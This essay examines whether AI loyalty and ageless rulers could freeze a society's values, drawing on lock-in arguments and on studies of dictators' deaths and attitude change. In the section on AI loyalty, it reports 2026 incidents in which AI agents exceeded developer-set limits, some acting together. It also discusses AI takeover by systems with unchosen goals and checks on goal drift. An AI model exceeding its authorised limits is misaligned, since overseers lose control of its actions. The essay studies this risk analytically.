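In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AGI to closely imitate his personality. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo (the Soviet Union's ruling committee), the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

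An uploaded Stalin would have different weaknesses from an AI imitation because it would have Stalin's own mind, including his wish for personal power. Every copy would share that wish and would know from introspection what the others were capable of. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that copies of a person may come into conflict because each pursues its own happiness, and that human minds drift in many ways a ruler might not want. Designers might be able to edit the copies to be more loyal and less changeable. MacAskill thinks digital people may eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, in which case an uploaded ruler could decide never to doubt a particular doctrine again.

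With an imitation, the designers could leave out the rivalry, so that every copy served the same leader or cause. But they might get something wrong. If the records contained little about Stalin's views on some subject, the AI would have to guess, and after his death nobody could ask him whether the guess was right. Error correction would then preserve the guess perfectly for a million years.

A biologically ageless ruler has only one body. If this ruler had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying by accident or assassination, the expected reign would be about 1,000 years, much longer than any human life but far short of a million years. AI guards and generals could remove the danger from disloyal humans. But nobody could restore the ruler to an earlier state, and the ruler would keep learning and changing as people do. That would give the ruler more opportunity to reconsider slavery than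 a system that kept returning to a stored original.

The fourth possibility, described by MacAskill, is that a dominant power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, along with enough control over the army and police to do it. The power would store copies of the AGI's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. It would periodically reload the original AGI to check that the working systems still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

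A single country could use AGI to enforce a constitution within its own borders, and two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify the goals of the other's military and police AI systems. No individual would need to stay alive or in charge for the enforcement to continue. The AGI would enforce the words its makers had agreed on, so a constitution would be very hard to get round whether it protected slavery or banned it. The outcome would depend on what the text said and whether it allowed amendments.

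### Feasible and likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that this kind of stability is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. They think there is a solid case that information could be preserved and disruption prevented, but are somewhat less certain that AI systems would keep carrying out a ruler's intentions. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

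They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. A ruler willing to give up economic growth and new technology would also avoid most of the experiences that might change anyone's values. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and alien civilisations or unexpected physics might interfere. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and say its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

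The chance that it will happen is lower than that 20%, because someone would also have to gain control of the world, want to keep it permanently, and get the technology right.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He thinks AGI will probably arrive within that time, and his 2025 essay cites Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also expects rapid progress in AI to concentrate power in one country or alliance, and to give leaders who can live indefinitely a stronger motive to keep it. But his estimate of a one-third fall covers many other causes, including extinction and the way people divide up space, so we can infer little from it about the chance of a single undying ruler.

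### Whether values survive learning

The third step assumes that a loyal AI system can learn without changing its goals. This would be easy if designers could keep the goals in a separate file, because error correction could then protect the file while everything else changed. Human values, however, seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can alter. If the values of AI systems turn out to be similar, the state can't protect them without also limiting what the systems learn.

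What a goal requires also depends on how its concepts are understood. Suppose the ruler's police have the goal of protecting property as people understood it in 1750, and they later encounter digital minds, artificial wombs and companies with no human owners. They will have to decide what counts as property and what counts as a person, and the old concept may not give a clear answer. If they came to understand "person" differently, they could end slavery without any change to the written goal.

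In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson argues that immortality is far from enough to make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change a great deal. People change their values during a single lifetime. Software doesn't die, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that AGI will have a separate and protected set of values.

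Hanson is right that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values, but the six steps rely on more than long life. A firm changes partly because its founders leave and it can't bring them back as they were when they started, whereas an AI state could restore its founding ruler in that way. Software usually rots because programmers modify it or the systems around it change. An old program still runs as before on a faithful copy of its original computer.

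An AI program stored long ago may no longer be useful. A mind from 1750 would understand very little about a world of fusion reactors and colonies on other planets, so it would need a long education before it could rule on anything important. The more it learned, the less it would resemble the mind that officials had stored. A stagnant world would largely avoid this problem, because its officials would have little new to explain. A growing world would have to accept either some drift from the original mind or some incompetence, which is the strongest reason to be less confident that a world could keep growing and stay stable permanently.

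### Whether AI systems would stay loyal

If alignment turned out to be impossible, no ruler could use AI staff in this way. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that if people still kept building more capable AI systems without learning to control them, the result would more likely be a world ruled by AI systems with goals nobody had chosen than a return to ordinary human politics. Moral progress would then depend on whether those systems could improve their values or would let anyone else act on better ones.

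Rulers could not rely on the AI agents of 2026 to protect them. In several incidents that year, agents exceeded the limits their developers had set, sometimes with large numbers of them acting together. Developers paused some of their work, and concern about whether a model would stay within its authorised limits also delayed a release.

Loyal AI may still be possible despite these failures, since the argument assumes that a ruler has centuries to work on the problem and a huge budget for testing. But the failures count against any plan to hold power permanently with agents like today's, because copying a disloyal general would leave the ruler worse off. They also weaken the case for majority voting, because agents that influence one another or share a flaw can fail together.

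### Whether competition would end

Even if AI systems did become loyal, the ruler would still have to defeat or contain every rival, and Hanson doubts that MacAskill has shown how this could happen. Hanson's review accuses MacAskill of mixing up two processes, one in which an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its values, and another in which competition continues until the fittest values win.

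Hanson argues that immortality doesn't produce a takeover, since we can easily imagine immortals competing with each other. Biologists used to think that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. Hanson thinks only one of the scenarios that MacAskill's book mentions comes close to explaining how an immortal power could impose its values everywhere. In that scenario, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson is sceptical of it, and even if it happened, he expects the winner would meet competitors from other parts of the universe in roughly a billion years.

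MacAskill's essay for Forethought, written three years later, offers ways around this objection. If AI makes technology advance faster and faster, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one, without any single AI outgrowing everyone else. Competition might also stop mattering if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. Several powers could then survive side by side, each with its own permanent ruler. MacAskill thinks this could happen if people settled other star systems and attackers could hardly ever take them.

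Karnofsky gave similar reasons in 2021. He suggested that a few months' lead in developing AI that automates research could amount to several centuries of technological progress. He also thought that the major powers might foresee this danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. But he called military rivalry the source of change most likely to survive, and did not claim that competition would end.

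Karnofsky imagined virtual environments, inhabited by digital people, that would reset whenever some important feature changed. Hanson objected that this would make little difference to the chance of lock-in, which would still require either a government of the whole civilisation or a large advantage for defenders. Without either, a society that kept resetting itself would lose to rivals that didn't.

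Karnofsky replied that locking in some things may put a state at very little disadvantage. Modern states have differed enormously in ideology and in how they treat their citizens, and still kept up with each other economically and militarily. That seems right, and a regime might keep a cruel law for thousands of years if the law made it no weaker. But competition would still put pressure on any arrangement that weakened the regime. A ruler who halted science to protect an ideology would be in serious danger from a neighbour who continued it.

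Continued competition could overthrow a bad ruler without bringing moral progress. Karnofsky points out that the results of competition might be quite predictable. If the most productive and aggressive digital beings kept winning, they could fill most of the galaxy and do little except gather resources. Hanson has argued that as digital workers multiply, they will have to work almost all the time just to survive. Whether slavery disappeared or spread in such a world might depend on whether free workers produced more than slaves.

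MacAskill would therefore like some limits on competition, such as rules to prevent any one country from becoming too populous, and a long period of debate before humanity does anything irreversible. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits could itself freeze the world's values. He expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under competition alone. If he is right, trying to protect moral progress from a permanent ruler could create one, and whether a change like the abolition of slavery ever happened would depend on who ran the institution meant to keep the debate open.

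## What happened when past rulers died

The argument that AI could keep the same rulers in power depends on death having been an important limit on rulers so far. Akhenaten's religion faded after he died, but that is one ancient case. Political scientists have studied the deaths of many recent rulers, and most of these deaths changed little about who governed.

In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They count a regime as surviving if the same group stays in power under the same rules for governing, whoever leads it. Uzbekistan fits the pattern of regimes outlasting their leaders, although the case is too recent to be in their data. Islam Karimov ruled the country from independence in 1991 until he died in September 2016. The constitution named the chairman of the Senate as interim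 successor, but the prime minister took over instead, and two months later the political system was still intact.

The two authors compared these deaths with all the other ways in which autocrats left power, such as coups, revolts and term limits. They give the main results in their own summary of the article, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

| | Natural death in office | All other exits |
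|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Leader's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| Share of fallen regimes that became democracies by the following year | 30% | 46% |

On these figures, about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, and only about three of those ten became democracies. Democracy therefore followed roughly 4% of the deaths, compared with about 26% of the other exits.

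The better figures for this research are that 87% of regimes survived and that the study ran to 2012, because both the authors' summary of the published study and Michigan State University's press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), give them. Some accounts give 92% and 2014 instead. Those numbers come from another article by the same authors, reprinted in Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy* and apparently written about a year earlier. That article also counts 79 deaths, so a larger sample doesn't explain the difference.

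Regimes usually survive a ruler's death because his supporters are still in place. A dictator who dies naturally in office has kept most of them to the end. They want to keep their privileges and could lose everything in a quarrel over the succession, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor quickly. Agreement is harder where the ruler had concentrated power in himself and left no strong party or military institution. Even so, only 22% of these highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of the more institutional ones.

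The gap between 87% and 43% is weaker evidence of the effect of death itself. A revolt often removes the ruler and the regime together, so we would expect fewer regimes to survive one. To measure the effect of a ruler's death, we would want to compare cases in which rulers died with similar cases in which they happened to live.

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) studied assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck, so the leaders who survived make a reasonable comparison group. On average, successful assassinations of autocrats led to sustained moves toward democracy.

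This is compatible with the finding that most regimes survive. For example, a death might raise the chance of democracy from 3% to 10% and still leave the old regime in place nine times out of ten. Assassination also differs from illness, which gives insiders time to prepare. A ruler who survives an attempt may respond with a crackdown, and part of the measured difference could then come from crackdowns after failed attempts.

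### How long an ageless dictator would last

Stalin died in 1953 after 26 years in power. Wiblin and Harris (2018) mention in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* that Stalin had a life-extension programme meant to make him immortal. They report Caplan's view that if it had worked, there would be an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

Their guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed. He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power, then modelled a world in which authoritarian rulers didn't age. In the model, they stayed in power only four years longer on average, an increase of about a third over the real average of about 12 years or slightly more.

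Sandberg's method uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that a ruler in power at the start of a year will lose power during that year. The hazard starts high because a new dictator has many enemies. It falls as he gets rid of his competitors, stays fairly low for a time, and then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old. Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, in which each characteristic of a ruler, such as age, multiplies an underlying hazard by some factor. Removing the effect of age from the model makes the late rise gentler but leaves the early years just as dangerous. Most dictators never reach the later years, when not aging would help them. Sandberg said that relatively few die at home in bed, because the men around them remove them first.

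He called this "a little statistical model" and gave no margin of error. Even if the estimate is exactly right, an average gain of four years is consistent with very different outcomes. Across a hundred dictators, it adds up to 400 extra years. Rivals might remove 90 of them before old age became a danger, while the other ten each ruled for 40 years longer. Or 99 might gain nothing while one ruled for an extra 400 years, and that one ruler would matter most for lock-in.

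Rulers who last for decades do leave power differently. In a second study, *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes that were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. Protests removed 24% and coups only 10%. The share who died in office was 40% among long-serving leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands, and 50% among those who were also at least 65.

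According to the political scientist Milan Svolik, the longer a dictator has been in office, the more likely he is to be firmly established, and the less likely his inner circle is to remove him. In the Soviet Union, insiders forced out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after nine. Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, who lasted longest of the country's eight leaders, died in office.

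These figures allow a very rough check on Caplan's estimate. Personal dictators who had passed both 20 years in power and the age of 65 ended up ruling for 36 years on average, about 16 years past the 20-year mark. That suggests their rule had around a 6% chance of ending each year, with natural death accounting for about half of that risk. If Stalin had faced no risk of natural death, only the remaining 3% a year, he would have had about a 14% chance of staying in power from 1953 to 2018. An 80% chance would require a risk of about 0.34% a year, roughly a ninth of that.

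Stalin may have been more secure than most of these men, though nobody can measure by how much. But 80% looks too high, at least if he still depended on human generals and policemen. Sandberg's four-year figure is also misleading as a forecast for Stalin, because it describes a typical dictator, and he had already survived the period in which most dictators fall.

Dictators have been getting older even without a cure for ageing. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the political scientist Jacob Nyrup finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The evidence favours two of the three explanations he tests, that medical advances keep dictators alive for longer and that dictators have become better at avoiding removal, over the third, that they are older when they first take power. Within a single lifetime, then, natural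 death and overthrow both seem to have become weaker limits on dictators. Nyrup links the trend to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict, and argues that stronger democratic institutions are needed to counter it.

### Regimes that survive and policies that don't

A regime can survive its ruler and still abandon much of what the ruler stood for. Suppose our slave-owning ruler of 1750 had died of a fever and his council of ministers had taken over. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz would count the regime as intact even if the council then freed every slave.

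The Soviet Union and China changed greatly after Stalin died in 1953 and Mao Zedong in 1976, even though the Communist Party kept power in both countries. As Caplan points out in a post for Econlib (2005), the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. These changes of leader spared people who would otherwise have died or gone to prison.

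Caplan concludes that how long totalitarianism lasts depends mainly on succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his argument that past totalitarian regimes ended either through foreign military defeat or because new leaders made the system less totalitarian. He adds that, while freer countries exist, a totalitarian regime can't keep up with them unless it exposes its future leaders to the outside influences that weakened Soviet Communists' faith. He therefore regards world government as a political danger and anything that solves the succession problem as a technological one.

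The improvements in the Soviet Union did not last. Khrushchev liberalised the country after Stalin's death, Brezhnev reversed this, and Gorbachev liberalised it again in the 1980s. In the five-state model, changes of leader let the country move back and forth within a set of communist policies for almost four decades before it left the set in 1991.

Two famous successions could also be exceptions. In a larger sample, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader leaves, particularly if he ruled for at least 20 years and concentrated power in himself. That supports Caplan, though the sample also includes leaders who lost power without dying. They add that the improvement may be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign.

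Caplan himself suggests another reason to expect the second ruler to be milder than the first. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, on Econlib, he argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, so prospects are bleak until the founding generation has died off. If he is right, the softening after Stalin and Mao is mainly evidence that both men were extreme. Replacing an unusually cruel ruler will tend to help because most possible successors are less cruel, and by the same reasoning, replacing an unusually humane one will tend to do harm.

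A weak successor can have a similar effect to a mild one. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2015) argues that when a dominant leader leaves a faceless successor, the regime "softens or decays" even if the successor tries to keep everything the same. People who rise under a dominant leader do so partly because they are no threat to him, and they are usually less capable of running the country.

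A reforming successor can fail too. When Bashar al-Assad succeeded his late father in Syria in 2000, he released political prisoners, eased restrictions on the press and expanded internet access. In the article that Madan reprints, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that powerful figures from his father's regime then blocked further changes. Assad became known for his brutality instead. The death of Ivory Coast's president Félix Houphouët-Boigny in 1993 had worse consequences, because it set off nationalist politics that helped cause a civil war nine years later.

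Long reigns may also make it harder for a country to recover when they end. In the 2022 study, democracy followed 24% of reigns that lasted at least 20 years and 48% of shorter ones. Among the long reigns of personal dictators aged 65 or older, the figure was only 8%. To stay in power, long-lasting rulers tend to weaken institutions, push aside competent officials and suppress civic groups, all of which a democracy would need. The figures can't prove that longer reigns do the damage, because dictators may also last longer where institutions are already weak. But if they do, a ruler who fell after two centuries could leave his subjects poorly placed to improve anything.

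### Removing one exit or both

By Sandberg's averages, ageing accounts for about a quarter of a typical dictator's risk of losing power. For the long-serving dictators in the 2022 study, natural death accounts for between about a third and a half. Stopping ageing alone would not come close to making either kind of ruler permanent, because he would have more time to lose power in other ways.

Imagine an established ruler with an 8% chance of losing power each year. Half of that is natural death, 3.9 percentage points are rivals and rebels, and the last 0.1 is everything else. His expected time left in power depends on which of these dangers he can remove:

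| Dangers removed | Remaining risk per year | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12.5 years |
| Natural death | 4% | 25 years |
| Rivals and rebels | 4.1% | about 24 years |
| Both | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The numbers are invented, and the third row overstates how long the ruler would last, because the risk of natural death climbs steeply in old age. But they illustrate why the two technologies are much more dangerous together. A life-extension drug alone would give this ruler another 12 or 13 years, and loyal AI staff alone would give him about the same. If he already had the staff, the drug would add more than nine centuries. A typical dictator mostly has to fear the people around him, so loyal staff would matter more to him than the drug.

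The table treats the dangers as independent, but they are not. According to Li, Yu and Zhang's (2015) study of 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011, a ruler who wants his work to continue after his death has to appoint a successor, but an impatient successor with power of his own can become the greatest threat to him. Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son helped provoke the elite unrest that preceded his fall in 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

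An ageless ruler would need no heir and could avoid this danger. However, some ambitious officials who now wait for an old ruler to die might try a coup instead. We can't tell from past cases which effect would be larger, because every official in them expected the ruler to die eventually.

Deaths in office also hide how long rulers could have kept power. When a dictator dies in office after 26 years, we learn that his rivals needed more than 26 years to remove him, but not whether they would have needed 30 or 3,000. Suppose that one autocrat in a hundred could hold power for a thousand years if he didn't age. A sample of 181 leaders would have about a 16% chance of containing no such autocrat, and if it did contain one, we couldn't distinguish him from the other dictators who died naturally in office.

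None of these rulers controlled the whole world, and all of them governed through other people. This dependence on others affects whether a regime's values last, as well as whether the regime survives. Khrushchev and Deng had both been senior figures under the rulers whose policies they later changed. If the Politburo had consisted of copies of Stalin, as MacAskill imagines, it would have had no member like Khrushchev to change those policies.

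There is only a little evidence on whether rulers improve if they stay long enough, and it is discouraging. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that, in the cases they reviewed, repression increased towards the end of long reigns, and it increased most under leaders who later died in office. They think such leaders have few other ways to survive after decades in power. An ageless ruler with loyal AI staff would be much safer and might have less need for repression, but would also have less to fear from ignoring objections.

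## Whether moral attitudes change through new generations or changed minds

Rulers' subjects also die, and some people think this is how societies improve. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are persuaded. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." The moral counterpart is the claim that old prejudices disappear mainly because the people who hold them die.

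We can't tell from the date of abolition alone whether British attitudes to the slave trade changed through new generations or changed minds. Someone who was 25 in 1750 would have been 82 when Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, so few of the adults who had taken it for granted in 1750 were still alive. That seems to fit the idea that attitudes change through new generations, but those adults would have died by then even if campaigners had won entirely by persuasion. To find out how much death contributes, we need to know who changed their minds and who was replaced.

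Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the scientific version of this question in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They looked at life-science fields in which an eminent researcher had died prematurely. Afterwards, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leaders while those leaders were alive. So a death can let new ideas in by changing who is heard, even if nobody was too old to be persuaded.

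### Settled dispositions and active updating

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, dropped the question. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) compares two accounts of how such changes happen.

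On the settled dispositions account, people form their views early in life and then keep them. Their survey answers may vary, perhaps because they misunderstood a question or had just seen something on the news, but they soon return to the same baseline. Public opinion then shifts through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place. On the active updating account, new experiences move the baseline itself, and it stays there until something else moves it. Public opinion can then also shift through within-cohort change, as people born in the same period change their views.

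Comparing old and young people at a single moment can't show whether attitudes change through new generations or changed minds. *Changing Hearts and Minds*, a chapter on the same survey, points out that older people are more likely to hold racist views, but that this doesn't mean people become more racist as they age. They may have held those views since childhood.

Researchers can separate the two accounts by interviewing the same people at least three times. Suppose a woman says in 2008 that abortion should be illegal after rape, and in 2010 that it should be legal. She may have changed her mind, or one of the answers may have been unusual for her. If she changed her mind, her 2010 answer predicts her 2012 answer better than her 2008 answer does. If her underlying view has stayed the same, the two answers are equally good evidence of it, and she is as likely to give the old answer in 2012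 as the new one.

Kiley and Vaisey put this into a formula for the expected third answer:

E(*y*₃) = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's three answers, *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how well the two earlier answers predict the last one. The important number is *φ*, the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. It equals 0.5 if everyone has settled views and rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more common.

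They applied the formula to 183 questions from the survey's panels of 2006 to 2014, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions and very little on most of the others. For example, 2,259 people answered the question about abortion after rape all three times, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they all had settled views, about 129 would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of about 18 people is less than 1% of the sample, and this question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

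No question showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample. The three that showed the most were about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, confidence in banks, and the chances of finding a good job. During these years the United States got a new president and went through a severe recession, so people could change their answers to those questions without changing their values.

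Gay rights were a clear exception among moral questions. Answers to all six gay rights questions showed individuals changing their minds, during a period of intense public debate when Barack Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Support for legal marijuana also rose sharply among Americans in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that shift mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

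Changes in behaviour lasted better than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes it easier to keep going, and someone who buys a gun still has it two years later. By the same reasoning, someone newly convinced that slavery is wrong might hold that view longer after joining an abolitionist society. A ruler who banned such societies could therefore weaken moral change without restricting what anyone could read.

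*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021) repeated the comparison with a method that fits rival models to each person's three answers instead of only predicting the last. It used the same 183 questions, counted separately in each of three panels to make 536 sets of answers, which the paper describes as more than 500 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the sets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about owning a gun, reading a newspaper and going to a bar. The second study makes it less likely that the original result came from the statistical method used, but it adds no new people.

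Both studies could easily miss slow moral change. Random errors in people's answers look like a return to a baseline, which makes views seem more settled than they are. The 2020 formula also can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, because the constant absorbs it. The later study partly answers this objection, because a model with no change in the average answer fitted acceptably in 83% of the sets. But four years is a short time. If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds in the same direction every two years, up to 20% would have done so after 40 years.

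### Cohorts that changed their views

Surveys repeated over several decades can detect slow change, although they question different people each time. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, used 25 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2004, which had 46,510 respondents according to the University of Vermont's *Aging Liberally*. They studied attitudes to the roles of women and black Americans, the civil liberties of atheists and gay people, and private matters such as the right to die. For each topic, they separated the change due to younger cohorts replacing older ones from the change within cohorts, both for people aged 18 to 39 and for people aged 60 or over.

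Older and younger people both changed their attitudes significantly, often more so among the older group and usually towards greater tolerance. The Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008) reports that older people were nearly three times as likely as younger ones to have moved towards disagreeing that personal failings, such as a lack of motivation, explain black Americans' disadvantages. Both groups, however, became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce.

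These results count against the idea that old people can't change, but they don't show that the old are more open-minded than the young. Danigelis told Live Science that on race the older group "had further to go". People who already hold a tolerant view can't move to it. A cohort may also become more tolerant without anyone in it changing their mind. If tolerant people tend to live longer, perhaps because they are better educated, they will make up a larger share of the cohort as it ages.

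Attitudes toward same-sex relationships best show how much each process can contribute, because they changed so much. The share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) used the answers of 39,772 people to estimate how much of this rise came from new generations and how much from changed minds.

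The within-cohort change is how much acceptance rose among people with the same year of birth. It was estimated at about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2018, or 21 points over the 16 years. The estimated contribution of cohort replacement is how much more accepting people were for each year later they were born, multiplied by the change in the population's average year of birth.

| Period | Total change in points | Within-cohort change (share of total) | Cohort replacement (share of total) |
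|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 (−131%) | 4.8 (137%) |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 (57%) | 4.9 (29%) |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 (79%) | 8.2 (31%) |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 (58%) | 17.4 (37%) |

The two parts don't add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to an uneven trend. Before 1991, people became slightly less accepting, but new, more tolerant cohorts made up for it. After 1991, changed minds and new generations both made opinion more accepting, and changed minds contributed more.

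This can be reconciled with the panel studies. Within-cohort change averaged about 0.6 points a year over the 45 years, or less than 2.5 points over a four-year panel. It was about twice as fast while the panels were running, and gay rights was the moral issue on which Kiley and Vaisey found the clearest updating. On most other issues, there was no comparable change to detect with either method.

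The two processes are hard to separate, however. A person's age and the current year determine their birth year, so researchers can't fully separate the effects of ageing, events and generation without further assumptions. Kranjac and Wagmiller also found that their estimate for cohort replacement over the full period fell by 46% when they controlled for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics. Part of the difference between cohorts may therefore come from things like longer schooling, which an ageless population could provide to its existing members.

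### Subjects that are hard to discuss

People may be less likely to change their minds about subjects they avoid discussing. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, tested this with 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They also asked 802 people in those countries how hard most of their compatriots would find each question to discuss. Suicide, euthanasia and abortion ranked among the hardest to discuss in most of the countries.

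For every question, the study compared two statistical models. One used only a respondent's birth cohort, and the other also let each cohort's average opinion rise or fall over time. If the simpler model explained the answers almost as well, cohort replacement was probably responsible for most of any lasting trend. The simpler model tended to do almost as well on the harder subjects, though the effect was modest. Overall, opinions on the harder subjects didn't clearly change more or less than opinions on the others.

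Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest two possible reasons why people might not reconsider their views on a sensitive subject. Those views may be too central to how they see the world, or people may so rarely hear what others think about the subject that nothing prompts them to reconsider. The data can't be used to tell which is right, because the survey questioned new people in each round. The eight countries also don't include China, India or any country with a Muslim majority.

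Attitudes to homosexuality changed more consistently across the eight countries than any others. In the United States, the simpler model had about 67% of the fuller model's explanatory power on this question. This measures something different from the 37% that Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute to cohort replacement, because the 67% includes differences between generations in any given year, whereas the 37% is a share of the change over time. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also cite two recent studies that found more change among adults. Raül Tormos (2021) found considerable within-cohort change on homosexuality across the OECD countries, and Philipp Lersch (2023) found that individuals change in adulthood, though by little compared with the lasting differences between them.

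If views on sensitive topics stay fixed because people don't discuss them, censorship would make moral change depend more on the young. If our ruler of 1750 punished anyone who spoke against slavery, older people would hear few arguments that might change their minds, and opinion would shift mainly as children grew up with other ideas. If people also stopped ageing and had few children, opinion might hardly shift at all.

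### What would have happened without turnover

Suppose support for abolishing slavery in a country rises from 40% to 70% over 50 years, and a researcher attributes 18 points of the rise to cohort replacement and 12 to changed minds. We might conclude that support would have reached only 52% if nobody had died or been born. The same subtraction with the real figures for same-sex relationships puts acceptance in 2018 at about 39% instead of 58%.

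But a decomposition shows only where the change took place, not what would have happened if one of the processes had stopped, because each may affect the other. Older people may change their minds because younger ones arrive. A father may give up his defence of slavery after years of argument with his daughter, and a politician may do so to win the votes of people her age. Researchers have found that people who know someone gay are more accepting, and if a generation was readier to come out, more of its parents and colleagues would have learned that they knew someone gay. If 8 of the 12 points in the example depended on the young in this way, support without turnover would have reached only 44%.

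The 52% figure could also be too low as a forecast for a longer period. Some opponents who died would have changed their minds if they had lived, and the abolitionists wouldn't have died either. Another 50 years of persuasion at the same rate would raise support to 64%.

A very low rate of persuasion can greatly change a population's attitudes if people live long enough. Suppose that 60% of an ageless population supports slavery, and that each year 0.4% of the remaining supporters permanently change their minds. Opponents of slavery would become a majority after about 46 years and reach 90% after about 450 years. In the first two years, only about 0.5% of the population would change their minds, and a survey panel would have trouble distinguishing that from no change.

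This happens only if people change their minds in one direction. If opponents of slavery also became supporters at half the rate that supporters became opponents, opposition would level off at two-thirds of the population. If the two rates were equal, it would level off at half. If most people's views were settled for good, it would stay close to 40% however long they lived. We can't tell from the panel studies which of these is right, because all the possibilities look much the same over four years.

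### Longer lives and the old guard

Commentators on Scroll.in see stagnation as the one serious ethical objection to extreme life extension. They argue that a society of very long-lived people would have to lower its birth rate to avoid overpopulation, and that slower generational turnover could "impede moral advancement" and might also make humanity more vulnerable to extinction.

Much longer lifespans could greatly slow moral change that comes through new generations. In a population of constant size where everyone lives to 80, people born in the last 40 years make up half the total. If everyone lived to 1,000, it would take 500 years for newcomers to become half. The share of people under 30 would fall from 37.5% to 3%, so they would have little influence in an election even if they all agreed.

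The Roots of Progress' *How curing aging could help progress* accepts that the problem of the "old guard" is real but lists several benefits of curing aging. There would be more people to make discoveries, they would have time to master several fields, and they would care more about the distant future because they expected to live in it. The essay leaves open whether the overall effect would be good. The third benefit is more relevant to morality than the first two, which mainly concern science and technology, but a slave owner who expected to live for 1,000 years would also have more to lose from abolition.

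A society can have new generations without anybody dying, provided it keeps growing. If no one died and births increased the population by 1% a year, half the people alive would always be under 70. Such growth couldn't last long on Earth, but it might in a civilisation that was spreading through space or included digital people. The newcomers would bring new opinions only if their parents or makers hadn't designed them to agree with their elders.

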